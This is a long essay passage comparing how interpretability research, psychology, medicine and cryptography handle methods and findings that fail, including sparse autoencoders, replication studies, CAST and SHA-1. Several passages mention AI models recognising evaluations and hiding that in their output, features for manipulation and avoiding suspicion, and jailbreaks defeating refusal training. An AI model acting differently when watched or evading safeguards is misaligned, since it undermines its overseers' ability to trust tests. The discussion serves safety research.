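|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
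| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing behaviour by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Good scores on these measures are therefore very weak evidence that an SAE has found a model's real concepts. The comparison doesn't show that trained SAEs have found nothing, since a better measure might distinguish them from the baseline.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he had learned little from the first half of 2024 and much more once the team began testing practical tasks. He thinks SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected explanations but do worse than simple methods when researchers already know which concept they want. His main example is Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic weakened this recognition by using the difference between the model's activations for a prompt about being in a test and those for a prompt about talking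 to a real user. SAEs did no better, despite years of work on them.

The team now recommends choosing a practical task that stands in for a larger safety goal, and trying simple methods such as prompting and linear probes before inventing new ones. It advises researchers who begin from curiosity to set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that checks what they think they have found. The team admits that such a task can become the wrong target. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could pass a test and still miss a careful liar.

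### Whether it was the right test

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the harmful-intent test measured the wrong thing. In his view, it tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and he had never seen strong reasons to expect that. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, he argued, a probe restricted to a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary linear probe.

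One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that such a large one suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. The probes on rebuilt activations are a better answer to Marks, because they weren't restricted to a few features and still lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) adds evidence from artificial data, where the researchers knew every true feature. The best SAE scored about 0.88 at detecting those features, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and linear probes scored 0.974. The probes could be expected to score higher because they learned from labelled examples, but an SAE that had recovered the true features would have come closer.

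Marks would have preferred a task in which people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may rely on. His own group had done this to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without any data labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, and Marks accepted that this made the SAE result less impressive.

Jørgensen and Hansen challenged the steering result. Wu and colleagues had relied on existing feature labels written by a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the topic tags that people give posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches. Steering with these features came close to the score Wu and colleagues had reported for a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, but prompting still scored higher. So at least some of the original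 failure came from bad labels and poor choice of features.

The comparison with fine-tuning is weaker than it looks, because the fine-tuning score came from the earlier, more complicated set of concepts. Prompting also scored better on the simpler tags, and fine-tuning might have too. The method also needs labelled data, which removes part of the reason for using an SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as controlled damage to a model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

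*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that linear probes can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. SAEs failed on them too, but a different way of computing the features recovered them in a small artificial example. This supports the team's view that it is hard to tell a fixable flaw from a fundamental one.

### Whether the rule is too impatient

Some critics accept the results but dislike the rule behind the decision. A 2026 forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that when researchers pursue both understanding and better scores on practical tasks, they end up improving scores at the expense of understanding. In its second year, a method that needs ten years of basic research may well perform worse than a simple alternative.

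How much weight this deserves depends on how often methods that eventually matter do badly at first. Suppose they do badly in 85% of early tests, and methods that never matter do badly in 90%. The four bad results that lowered confidence to 16% in the earlier example would then lower it only from 50% to about 44%. Google DeepMind expects useful methods to show some benefit earlier than this example assumes, partly because it wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It says that ambitious research is one bet among several and that people should judge it by what it makes possible, not that it should stop.

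The rule is more convincing as a way for one team to choose its next project than as a verdict on a method. Other groups can keep working on SAEs with little effect on DeepMind, and some have had encouraging results. Researchers had often complained that features change when someone trains a larger SAE, but *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found that many features of small SAEs reappear in all the larger ones, across sizes from 512 to 131,072 features. This is progress on one known problem, although the result comes from two models that turn text into numerical summaries, not from chat assistants.

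### How researchers use SAEs in 2026

Developers now mostly use SAEs for the exploratory work that DeepMind wanted to keep. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists SAE features among its practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Academic researchers have found other uses, such as distinguishing inputs that resemble a model's training data from inputs that don't (*At the Edge of Understanding*, 2026).

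Even in exploratory work, an SAE needs to be compared with something simpler. When Marks and others challenged researchers to uncover a model's hidden goal, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative. A newer alternative to SAEs also needs no labelled data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. During the audit of Opus 4.6, this revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention it. On a benchmark for investigating a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with this tool beat the alternatives, sometimes without access to the training data. The forum critic warns that the descriptions can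 contain fabrications. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported their audit findings with independent methods, and other users of the tool would need to do the same.

Some researchers now doubt the original reason for building SAEs. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that people can describe individual neurons in language models concisely and predict when they will respond. Cammarata, a co-author, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. In the image model that had seemed most tangled, ordinary improvements to the design made at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. If the same holds for language models, researchers could study neurons directly, without an SAE. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Two teams could test it by looking for the same hidden goal, one using neurons and the other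 using SAE features.

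## Psychology and medicine: what happens after a finding does not hold up

After several disappointing results, Google DeepMind's team set aside a method it had favoured and explained why. Psychologists and doctors have faced this kind of decision far more often, and researchers have measured how both groups respond. Psychologists tend to change their minds in the right direction but not far enough. Doctors have gone on using some treatments for years after a large trial found them harmful.

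### How far psychologists change their minds

A replication repeats an earlier study, usually with many more participants, to see whether the result appears again. McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, questioned 1,096 psychologists before and after large replication projects retested a set of published findings. Each psychologist read summaries of up to three studies and estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial, meaning a difference between two groups of at least a tenth of a standard deviation. A year to 18 months later, they read a summary of the replication and answered again. In half of the design, participants also forecast, before the results came out, how they would react to various outcomes.

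McDiarmid compared the answers with a Bayesian model. It treats a person's belief about the size of an effect as a bell curve and averages it with the replication's result, giving more weight to whichever is more precise:

combined estimate = (p₁ × m₁ + p₂ × m₂) / (p₁ + p₂)

Here m₁ is the person's best guess, m₂ is the replication's result, and each p is a precision (1 divided by the square of the standard deviation). Suppose someone expects an effect of 0.25 and is 85% sure it is more than trivial. If a large replication then finds 0.05, the combined estimate is about 0.07, and the probability that the effect is more than trivial falls to 27%.

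| Average belief that the effect is more than trivial | When the replication should lower belief | When it should raise belief |
|---|---|---|
| Before the replication | 63.2% | 68.0% |
| Forecast by the psychologists themselves | 30.8% | 70.0% |
| After the replication | 28.1% | 80.0% |
| Bayesian model | 5.2% | 97.5% |

The psychologists updated their beliefs a lot, and at least as much as they had predicted, but their updates in both directions were much smaller than the model's.

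The model assumes complete trust in the replication, which may be unrealistic, since the replication team may have made mistakes or changed something that mattered. Someone who started at 63% and thought there was a 40% chance that the replication was uninformative would end at about 28%, almost exactly where the psychologists did. But distrust can't explain the whole gap, because when people gave the replication top marks for quality and for similarity to the original, they still ended at 16.7% on average, compared with the model's 4.0%.

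Contrary to McDiarmid's expectation, there was little sign that people protected the findings they cared about. Psychologists who believed strongly in an effect did not clearly become harsher about the replication's methods once they knew its result. Those who most wanted an effect to be real lowered their belief in it more than others did. Among people who started equally confident, those with a stake in the effect ended only slightly more confident than the rest. People who scored higher for intellectual humility updated a little more, while expertise in bias made no difference.

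This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to AI developers. The psychologists judged studies that McDiarmid had assigned to them, so few were likely to be judging their own work, and they faced no penalty for a wrong answer. A company that has built a product around a safety technique has much more to lose by doubting it.

### What happens to citations

Researchers also show what they believe by what they cite. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) tracked citations of 80 papers that three replication projects had retested in psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. The papers that failed to replicate had been cited about 16 more times a year than those that replicated, and the gap stayed the same after the failures became public. Only 12% of later citations of the failed papers mentioned the failure.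 Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, describes similar results from case studies of contradicted psychology papers. In those studies, only half of the later papers that mentioned the doubts offered arguments or evidence for the original finding.

*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) reports a more hopeful result for 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. After the failure, the papers averaged 20.8 citations a year, 14% fewer than the 24.1 expected from their earlier citations, and the gap grew with time.

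Both results can be right, because they rest on different comparisons. Clark and colleagues looked only at papers that failed to replicate, comparing their citations before and after the replications. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy compared those failures with papers that replicated successfully. In their data, after adjusting for the papers' age, citations fell in both groups once the replications appeared, by about nine a year for the failures and about eight for the successes. Such a decline looks like self-correction if only the failures are examined, but not when the successes declined by nearly as much.

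Short follow-up and a small sample may explain some of the difference too. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data ended in 2019, one to four years after the replications, and covered only 40 papers that failed to replicate. Clark and colleagues estimate that about 100 such papers are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the immediate drop.

If failed and successful papers decline together, some of the 14% decline has little to do with the failures. Clark and colleagues accept that new methods, general criticism of older research and other causes may have contributed. Even if the failures caused the whole decline, the correction is modest, since a failed paper keeps about six of every seven citations it would have had. SIPS's *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?* (2026), a conference abstract, outlines a better design that draws on over 1,000 replications and compares the failed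 papers with matched controls.

Formal retraction appears to have a clearer effect. Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, found that highly cited papers lose more citations after a retraction than less cited ones. They suggest that news of a retraction spreads further when many people already know the result and have a reason to care.

### When the original authors concede

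Readers take a contradiction much more seriously if the original authors accept it. Eriksson and Simpson (2013), in *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings*, asked 182 American online workers to imagine that other researchers had contradicted a published finding. The workers estimated how likely the finding was to be valid in each of four versions of the story.

| Where the contradiction appeared | Original authors silent | Original authors accept it |
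|---|---|---|
| In a different journal | 58.6% | 20.8% |
| In the same journal | 41.3% | 13.9% |

The story was hypothetical, and everyone read all four versions, with the authors' acceptance always last, which may have exaggerated the difference. In a further experiment, Eriksson and Simpson described a real finding about wealth inequality to 73 people with at least a master's degree in social science. Even these trained readers judged the evidence partly by where it was published. Their belief in the finding dropped by 20.9 points when the contradiction appeared in the same prestigious journal, but by only 8.7 when it appeared in a lower-ranked one.

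The authors' reaction is a better guide. Authors know their own study well and usually want to defend it, so they rarely concede without good reason. If they would concede 40% of the time when their finding is false and 2% of the time when it is true, a concession lowers a 50% belief in the finding to about 5%. Redwood's public correction of its injury classifier was strong evidence for the same reason. Silence from a company is harder to interpret, because it may have legal or competitive reasons to say nothing.

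### How researchers found 396 medical reversals

A medical reversal occurs when better evidence shows that an established practice is no better than what it replaced, or than doing less. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) searched systematically for reversals in the research articles published in *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017, and in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. Earlier work had already covered the preceding decade of the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

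Of the 7,036 articles, 3,017 tested a medical practice in a randomised trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance. The team removed 1,373 trials of new practices, and another 1,229 in which an established practice did well or the result was unclear. This left 415 possible reversals. For each one, the team looked for a systematic review, which combines the evidence from many studies, and dropped 19 practices that a review supported.

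Reviews confirmed 209 of the remaining 396 reversals. Reviews were inconclusive for 109, and the team found none for the other 78, so a little under half of the reversals each rest mainly on one trial. The team also counted a practice as established if even a few doctors used it outside trials.

The 396 reversals make up 13% of all the trials but about 24% of those that tested an established practice, so wide use is poor evidence that a practice works. The 24% figure can't be applied to medicine as a whole, because researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt.

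Funding also seems to matter. Non-industry sources alone funded 64% of the reversal trials, and industry alone funded 9%. By comparison, industry funded between 35% and 49% of the trials on a large public register from 2006 to 2014. A company that sells a treatment has little reason to pay for a trial that might end its sales.

### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat and raised the death rate

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes how these beats can develop into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping properly. Drugs that suppressed extra beats therefore looked likely to save lives.

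US regulators approved one of these drugs, flecainide, in the mid-1980s for a more dangerous rhythm disorder. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that early safety data had already linked the drug to new rhythm problems, particularly in people with heart disease. In 1987 researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test whether suppressing extra beats after a heart attack prevented sudden death.

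*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the results for flecainide and a similar drug, encainide. The trial enrolled 1,498 patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Researchers gave 755 of them one of the drugs and 743 a placebo. They stopped this part of the trial after an average of ten months because patients on the drugs were dying 2.5 times as often as those on the placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and 3.6 times as often from rhythm problems. A second trial, of a third drug, ended early in 1992 for the same reason.

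The drugs had suppressed the extra beats, as doctors hoped. But extra beats were a surrogate measure, an easily measured stand-in for survival, and they reflected only one of the ways the drugs could affect it. The drugs could also cause fatal rhythm problems, so even a careful count of extra beats could not have shown the net effect on survival. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* values such trials because they measure outcomes like death directly. AI developers face the same difficulty when a test score stands in for safety, as Sonnet 4.5's near-perfect record on staged dilemmas did.

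*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* contrasts two philosophers' explanations of what went wrong. Howick uses the case to argue that statistical evidence from trials deserves more weight than reasoning about how a drug works. Holman argues that drug companies' financial interests distorted the evidence, so the case can't be used to decide which kind of evidence is better. Both explanations can be true, since an incomplete theory is easier to believe when somebody profits from it.

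Doctors did respond to CAST, and some reviewers think they went too far. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that use of this class of drugs fell for decades and that doctors turned to another class with serious side effects of its own. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* considers the official warning justified for patients who have had a heart attack and whose hearts pump weakly. It objects that doctors applied the result to many other heart conditions the trial hadn't covered.

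Doctors still prescribe flecainide for atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's upper chambers, and *Flecainide How and When* suggests that they may prescribe it too little. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* cites a comparison of 236 patients who took flecainide for such disorders with 154 patients from a research clinic, which found no significant difference in six-year survival. The groups were small and patients were not randomly assigned to them. The comparison is therefore fairly weak evidence that the drug is safe for these patients, though CAST was also weak evidence that it is dangerous for them.

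### Tight blood sugar control in intensive care

Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar. In 2001 a team in Leuven, Belgium, reported that fewer patients in a surgical intensive care unit died when doctors used insulin to keep blood sugar between 80 and 110 milligrams per decilitre, roughly the normal range. According to NEJM Journal Watch, critical care organisations pushed hard for both surgical and medical units to adopt the practice early. In 2006 the Leuven team could not reproduce the benefit in its own medical unit.

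Official support kept growing anyway. According to *Quantity Over Quality*, a US programme for improving surgical care made tight control one of its quality measures, and hospitals began to apply the measure outside surgical units too. In 2007 and 2008, two American medical associations recommended tight control for critically ill patients and rated the evidence for it grade A.

A much larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, published its results in 2009. It had 6,104 patients and compared tight control, with a target of 81 to 108, with ordinary control, with a target of 180 or less, according to Wiki Journal Club's *NICE SUGAR*. *The Emperor Has No Clothes?* reports that 27.5% of the patients under tight control died, compared with 24.9% of the others. That is about one extra death for every 38 patients under tight control. Doctors could not have noticed this from experience, because in a unit that treated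 a hundred such patients, 27 or 28 would have died instead of 25.

In *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control*, Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015) studied the records of 353,464 patients in 113 American intensive care units from 2001 to 2012. Before the Leuven trial, 17.2% of patients had tightly controlled blood sugar on their first day. The share then rose by about 1.7% a quarter. After NICE-SUGAR, the share did not change, even though the American College of Physicians (ACP) advised against tight control in 2011. The title of ACP's *ICUs were faster to adopt tight glycemic control than to deadopt it* (2015) summarizes the difference, although adoption had also been fairly slow.

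Doctors do seem to have reacted. The share of patients with dangerously low blood sugar, the main risk of too much insulin, fell by 22% immediately after NICE-SUGAR. Niven and colleagues measured blood sugar on the first day, not doctors' instructions, so some units may have stopped the most aggressive treatment without this showing in the main figure. The data end three years after the trial, and practice may have changed later.

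Hospitals elsewhere avoided the problem by waiting. *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* examined 49 intensive care units and found that none had used intensive insulin treatment before NICE-SUGAR, so they did not have to abandon it. A commentary that ACP quotes advises hospitals to introduce new practices gradually and, where possible, to wait for several good trials and reports from ordinary use.

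A practice can also end quickly if people can no longer carry it out. *Impact of Trials on Clinical Practice* tracks how a London hospital treated 1,150 cases of septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When trial evidence went against one expensive drug and the manufacturer withdrew it, doctors stopped using it. When another trial went against steroids, doctors used them less but did not stop.

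### A framework for withdrawing practices

In *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* (2015), Niven, Mrklas and colleagues reviewed 109 publications on how medicine abandons practices and found 43 different terms for doing so. Active efforts to change what doctors do worked best. Only two of the publications discussed how to stop an abandoned practice from coming back.

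*Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* (Prasad and Ioannidis, 2014) proposes a different rule for each of three groups of medical practices. Doctors should abandon contradicted practices, which good trials have found to be ineffective or harmful. Researchers should test unproven practices, which are in use without adequate evidence. Authorities should restrict new practices until good evidence exists, because withdrawing them later is difficult.

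Prasad and Ioannidis's main example of a contradicted practice is the use of stents, small tubes that hold an artery open, for people with stable chest pain. In 2007 a large trial found that routinely adding stents to good drug treatment did not improve results. Stent procedures in the United States fell by 13% the following month but had recovered by 2010. Supporters of stents criticised the trial and later pointed to a new one in which stents reduced the need for further procedures, though not deaths or heart attacks. Prasad and Ioannidis reply that the two trials largely agree, since it took about 12 stents to prevent one later procedure in the first trial and about 10 in the second.

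They call this kind of effort "practice resuscitation" and propose a rule to limit it. Anyone who wants to revive a contradicted practice must produce evidence at least as rigorous as the study that contradicted it, with equally demanding outcomes and comparisons. Until then, insurers can restrict payment and regulators can withdraw approval. Under the same rule in AI safety, a defence broken in an adaptive evaluation could not regain its reputation by withstanding a fixed list of old attacks.

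Unproven practices are far more common. Prasad and Ioannidis cite an analysis in which the evidence could neither support nor refute 49% of the treatments covered by a major collection of reviews. Since nobody can test everything at once, they would start with practices that have the weakest evidence, cost the most, are the most widely used or have known harms. They also favour testing a practice when the test costs much less than the practice itself, or when good alternatives exist. They would consider whether the practice's supporters would accept a negative result, because a trial that changes nobody's behaviour wastes money. People without a financial interest should choose and run the tests.

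The model for handling new practices is Medicare's treatment of a stent for narrowed arteries in the brain. US regulators allowed the stent's use in 2005 based on one small study without a control group. The following year Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to pay for it only within a randomised trial, and kept to this despite pressure from the manufacturer. In the trial's results, released in 2011, 14.7% of patients with the stent had a stroke or died within 30 days, compared with 5.8% of those on medical treatment alone. Because of Medicare's decision, only a few hundred Americans had received the stent by then.

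The framework depends on someone having the power to enforce it, and opponents can dispute what counts as a reason to stop. Two trials found no benefit from having staff wear gowns and gloves with every patient who carries resistant bacteria, but some experts argued that hospitals should continue unless the practice proved harmful. That position is reasonable for a free precaution, but weaker when the precaution takes time and money or makes people less careful about other protection.

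### Where the comparison with AI safety holds and where it breaks

The stent and blood sugar cases suggest that publishing a contrary result is often not enough to change what people do. Practice changed faster when a manufacturer withdrew the product or an insurer refused to pay. AI safety has few equivalents, because the company that makes a model usually decides which tests it must pass and what to do if it fails.

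People in both fields can also overreact. Doctors who stopped giving flecainide to patients unlike those in CAST made much the same mistake as someone who concludes from a jailbreak that refusal training is useless. Both have strong evidence, but only against a narrower claim.

A failed replication usually means something different from a successful bypass. *Epistemic Functions of Replicability in Experimental Sciences* argues that if many well-run replications fail, the original hypothesis is probably false, or the result depended on details of the first experiment. In the projects that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy studied, the effects that failed to replicate were close to zero on average, so there was probably little effect to begin with. By contrast, the refusal training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro had a real effect that anyone can reproduce, but a known jailbreak bypassed it.

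CAST is a closer parallel for many failed defences. Papernot and colleagues were right that defensive distillation stopped the attacks of the time, just as doctors were right that flecainide suppressed extra beats. The mistake in both cases was to infer protection against something nobody had measured.

AI security also differs from medicine in that attackers study a defense in order to defeat it. A treatment that works for 95% of the people in a good trial should keep working for about 95% of similar people, but a filter that stops 95% of attacks may stop hardly any once attackers learn which ones get through. Bacteria do become resistant to antibiotics, but through natural selection rather than deliberate study. Average results from a fixed set of tests therefore go out of date much faster in AI security than in most of medicine.

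Many AI failures are easier to confirm than medical ones. The NICE-SUGAR trial of blood sugar control needed thousands of patients to detect a 2.6-percentage-point difference in death rates, while anyone with access to the same model can often repeat a jailbreak in minutes, so developers have less reason to doubt that the failure is real. They can still argue about how much it matters. Hidden faults are more like the blood sugar case, since only a well-designed comparison will reveal them.

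AI models also change much faster than patients do. Eight years passed between the Leuven trial and NICE-SUGAR, but human bodies had not changed, so both results applied to the same kind of patient. An AI company might replace its main model dozens of times in eight years. A technique's failure or success on an old model may not apply to the current one, so developers need to repeat important tests on each new model instead of waiting a decade for evidence to build up.

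AI companies can also withdraw a technique far more quickly than a health system can. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o for all ChatGPT users in about a day, whereas ending tight blood sugar control meant persuading the staff of thousands of hospital units. Open-weight models are an exception, because their developers have even less control over them than a medical association has over doctors.

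## Cryptography: how a weakened standard is reviewed and withdrawn

Unlike doctors, cryptographers face opponents who adapt, so they routinely attack one another's designs. They also have procedures for responding when an attack succeeds. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the cryptographic standards that federal agencies use, reviews them periodically, and withdraws those that have become too weak.

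### How cryptographers grade an attack

Cryptographers measure a design's strength by how many steps the best known attack needs, usually written as a power of two. If a designer claims that breaking a system takes 2¹²⁸ steps, an attack that takes 2¹²⁰ refutes the claim, even though nobody could carry it out. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, calls this an "infamously low bar" for considering a standard broken. Users therefore need to know whether anyone could run the attack and whether it works on the version they use.

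The least serious result is a theoretical weakness, where an attack needs less computation than the claimed strength implies but still far too much to carry out. A practical attack on a reduced version is more worrying because the full version may have less security margin than people thought, and a practical attack on the version in use is an emergency.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives two recent examples of attacks on reduced versions. One weakened a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, that had some of its rounds of scrambling removed. The other targeted HAWK, a proposed design for digital signatures. According to an article on fast-feed, designers publish weakened "challenge instances" so that others can attack them. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the HAWK attack cut the estimated work for the smallest version, HAWK-256,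 from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion steps a second, that work would take less than five minutes instead of about 585 years.

The two larger versions also lost strength, but breaking them remained impractical. For HAWK-512, the estimated number of steps needed fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which would still take about ten million years at a billion billion steps a second.

### SHA-1, from first attack to withdrawal

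A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string called a hash. SHA-1 hashes are 160 bits long. Signers usually sign the hash instead of the whole message, so two messages with the same hash also share a signature. Such a pair is called a collision. An attacker who finds one could get someone to sign a harmless document and then attach the signature to a fraudulent one.

Finding a SHA-1 collision by trial and error takes about 2⁸⁰ attempts, because that many messages form nearly 2¹⁶⁰ pairs. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method that needed about 2⁶⁹, roughly two thousand times fewer. This was still too much computation for anyone to try in public.

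| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1995 | NIST publishes SHA-1 as part of a federal standard |
| 2005 | Researchers announce the theoretical collision attack |
| March 2006 | NIST tells agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical, and to use its successor, SHA-2, after 2010 |
| 2011 | NIST deprecates SHA-1 for new signatures |
| 2013 | NIST disallows it for signatures, with limited exceptions |
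| 1 January 2017 | Certificate authorities stop issuing SHA-1 certificates |
| February 2017 | Researchers publish the first collision |
| 2020 | Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin publish a more damaging attack |
| December 2022 | NIST announces the final withdrawal date |
| 31 December 2030 | NIST's approval of SHA-1 ends for all protective uses |

The whole process takes 25 years, but the most dangerous use of SHA-1, in website certificates, ended much earlier. Certificates let a browser check that a website is genuine, and a forged one could let an attacker impersonate a bank. According to SecurityWeek, certificate authorities, the companies that issue certificates, stopped using SHA-1 less than two months before the public collision. Even that may have been too late, since an attacker with enough money could have found a collision earlier and kept it secret.

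Some of the delay was deliberate. Collisions matter for signatures but not for every use of a hash function, so NIST's successive policies still allowed SHA-1 for tasks such as generating random numbers (NIST, 2022). NIST decided to end those uses too after attacks on them became more severe. It restricted SHA-1 where the evidence counted against it, much as doctors kept flecainide for some heart conditions.

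The rest of NIST's handling of SHA-1 is harder to defend. In its 2006 policy, NIST told agencies to use SHA-2 for signatures after 2010, but Vumetric's *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030* (2022) dates the actual ban to 2013. NIST gave agencies nearly identical instructions in 2012 and again in 2015. It already had a replacement, because it had standardised SHA-2 before the 2005 attack. It also ran a competition for another alternative, SHA-3, which it published in 2015.

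The main obstacle to withdrawing SHA-1 was the amount of software that still contained it. Vumetric's *Goodbye SHA-1* (2022) counts 2,272 cryptographic libraries officially approved since January 2018 that still supported it. Federal agencies can only use approved components, and each component needs a new approval every five years. Chris Celi, a computer scientist at NIST, said companies would have eight years to submit new versions, and advised them to start early because of backlogs. A single remaining use can also delay full removal. In *SHA1 removal due to new NIST requirements*, a discussion on Mozilla's bug tracker, a developer explains that Firefox couldn't fully switch SHA-1 off while Mozilla was still signing browser extensions with it.

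Formal procedure added more time. NIST opened its review in June 2022, proposed removing SHA-1 that December, and confirmed the decision in March 2023, when it had not yet begun drafting the revised standard (NIST, 2023). To withdraw a federal standard completely, NIST must also invite public comments and get the Secretary of Commerce's approval, as in *Proposed Withdrawal of FIPS 198-1, Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2025).

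### SIKE and HAWK: candidates that were cheap to drop

SIKE was a candidate for post-quantum encryption, which is meant to resist future quantum computers. In July 2022 NIST chose its first post-quantum algorithms and kept SIKE in the competition as a possible alternative. Before the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of the Belgian university KU Leuven, published an attack that didn't need a quantum computer. On a single processor core, it took about an hour to recover a key for the smallest version that SIKE's designers had proposed for use. The designers soon acknowledged that SIKE was insecure and that nobody should use it.

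SIKE failed without the decade of warning that came with SHA-1. It went from having no known practical attack to having one that an ordinary computer could run. Microsoft's $50,000 prize for breaking a much smaller version had gone unclaimed for about a year, and the new attack broke that version in about six minutes. That year without a break was weak evidence of SIKE's strength, because the attack relied on mathematics that few people working on SIKE had thought to apply.

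Dropping SIKE caused little disruption because almost nothing depended on it. Google and Cloudflare had tested it, but only alongside an established algorithm that protected the data by itself. There were no standards to revise or approved products to replace. NIST had also just chosen a different encryption method, now called ML-KEM, and still had other candidates in reserve. The designers, who had spent years on SIKE, bore most of the loss.

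HAWK ended in a similar way in 2026, even though its larger versions remained impractical to attack. Its designers withdrew it 17 hours after the attack became public, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum. They had been able to consider the attack since June, when Anthropic showed it to them. They could have argued for larger keys instead, but withdrawing a candidate disrupts no users. Prasad and Ioannidis wanted medical authorities to restrict new treatments early for much the same reason.

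### The lattice results of November 2026

ML-KEM is a much harder case because people already rely on it. Martin reports that it protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the web's traffic. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, both rest on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some problems about these grids are easy to solve with a secret key but seem extremely hard without one. The standards use structured lattices, which have extra algebraic patterns that make the calculations faster but may help an attacker.

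On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results on lattices. An internal version of Claude found the results, and the program Lean checked the proofs. Three papers support the security of lattice systems. The other describes a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems much faster than earlier methods as the problems become very large.

Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes CIRG as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared on the same day as the papers, so readers learned of the attack and its practical limits at the same time.

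The assessment gives the attack's running time, for a fixed number of lattice components, as:

n^(O(log n))

Here n is the size of each component, called its degree, and O(log n) means at most some constant times the logarithm of n. The formula grows much more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ, but it leaves out the constant, which can be large. Purely for illustration, suppose the constant is 20, with logarithms to base 2, and compare the attack with one that takes 2ⁿ steps.

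| Degree n | Exponential attack | New type of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |

In this example, the new attack performs far worse than the older ones at the smaller sizes and better only when n reaches the thousands. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain strength by using more components. CIRG estimated that breaking their smallest versions with the new method would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a scale it called "galactic". The older attacks are also far from practical, but they need much less computation.

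The result is therefore a theoretical weakness, but CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon. It considers it an open question whether those improvements will make the standards any easier to break. CIRG found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, or in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. According to Newsroom America, Anthropic said its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen.

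People had started with different levels of confidence. One researcher told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that the result was a theoretical surprise. But in June the cr.yp.to blog (2026) had argued that no expert would now advocate ideal lattices, a simpler structured type, as a foundation for security.

CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It advised users to choose the highest security level they can support and encouraged hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organisations already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a hurried change would be a greater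 risk than the attack.

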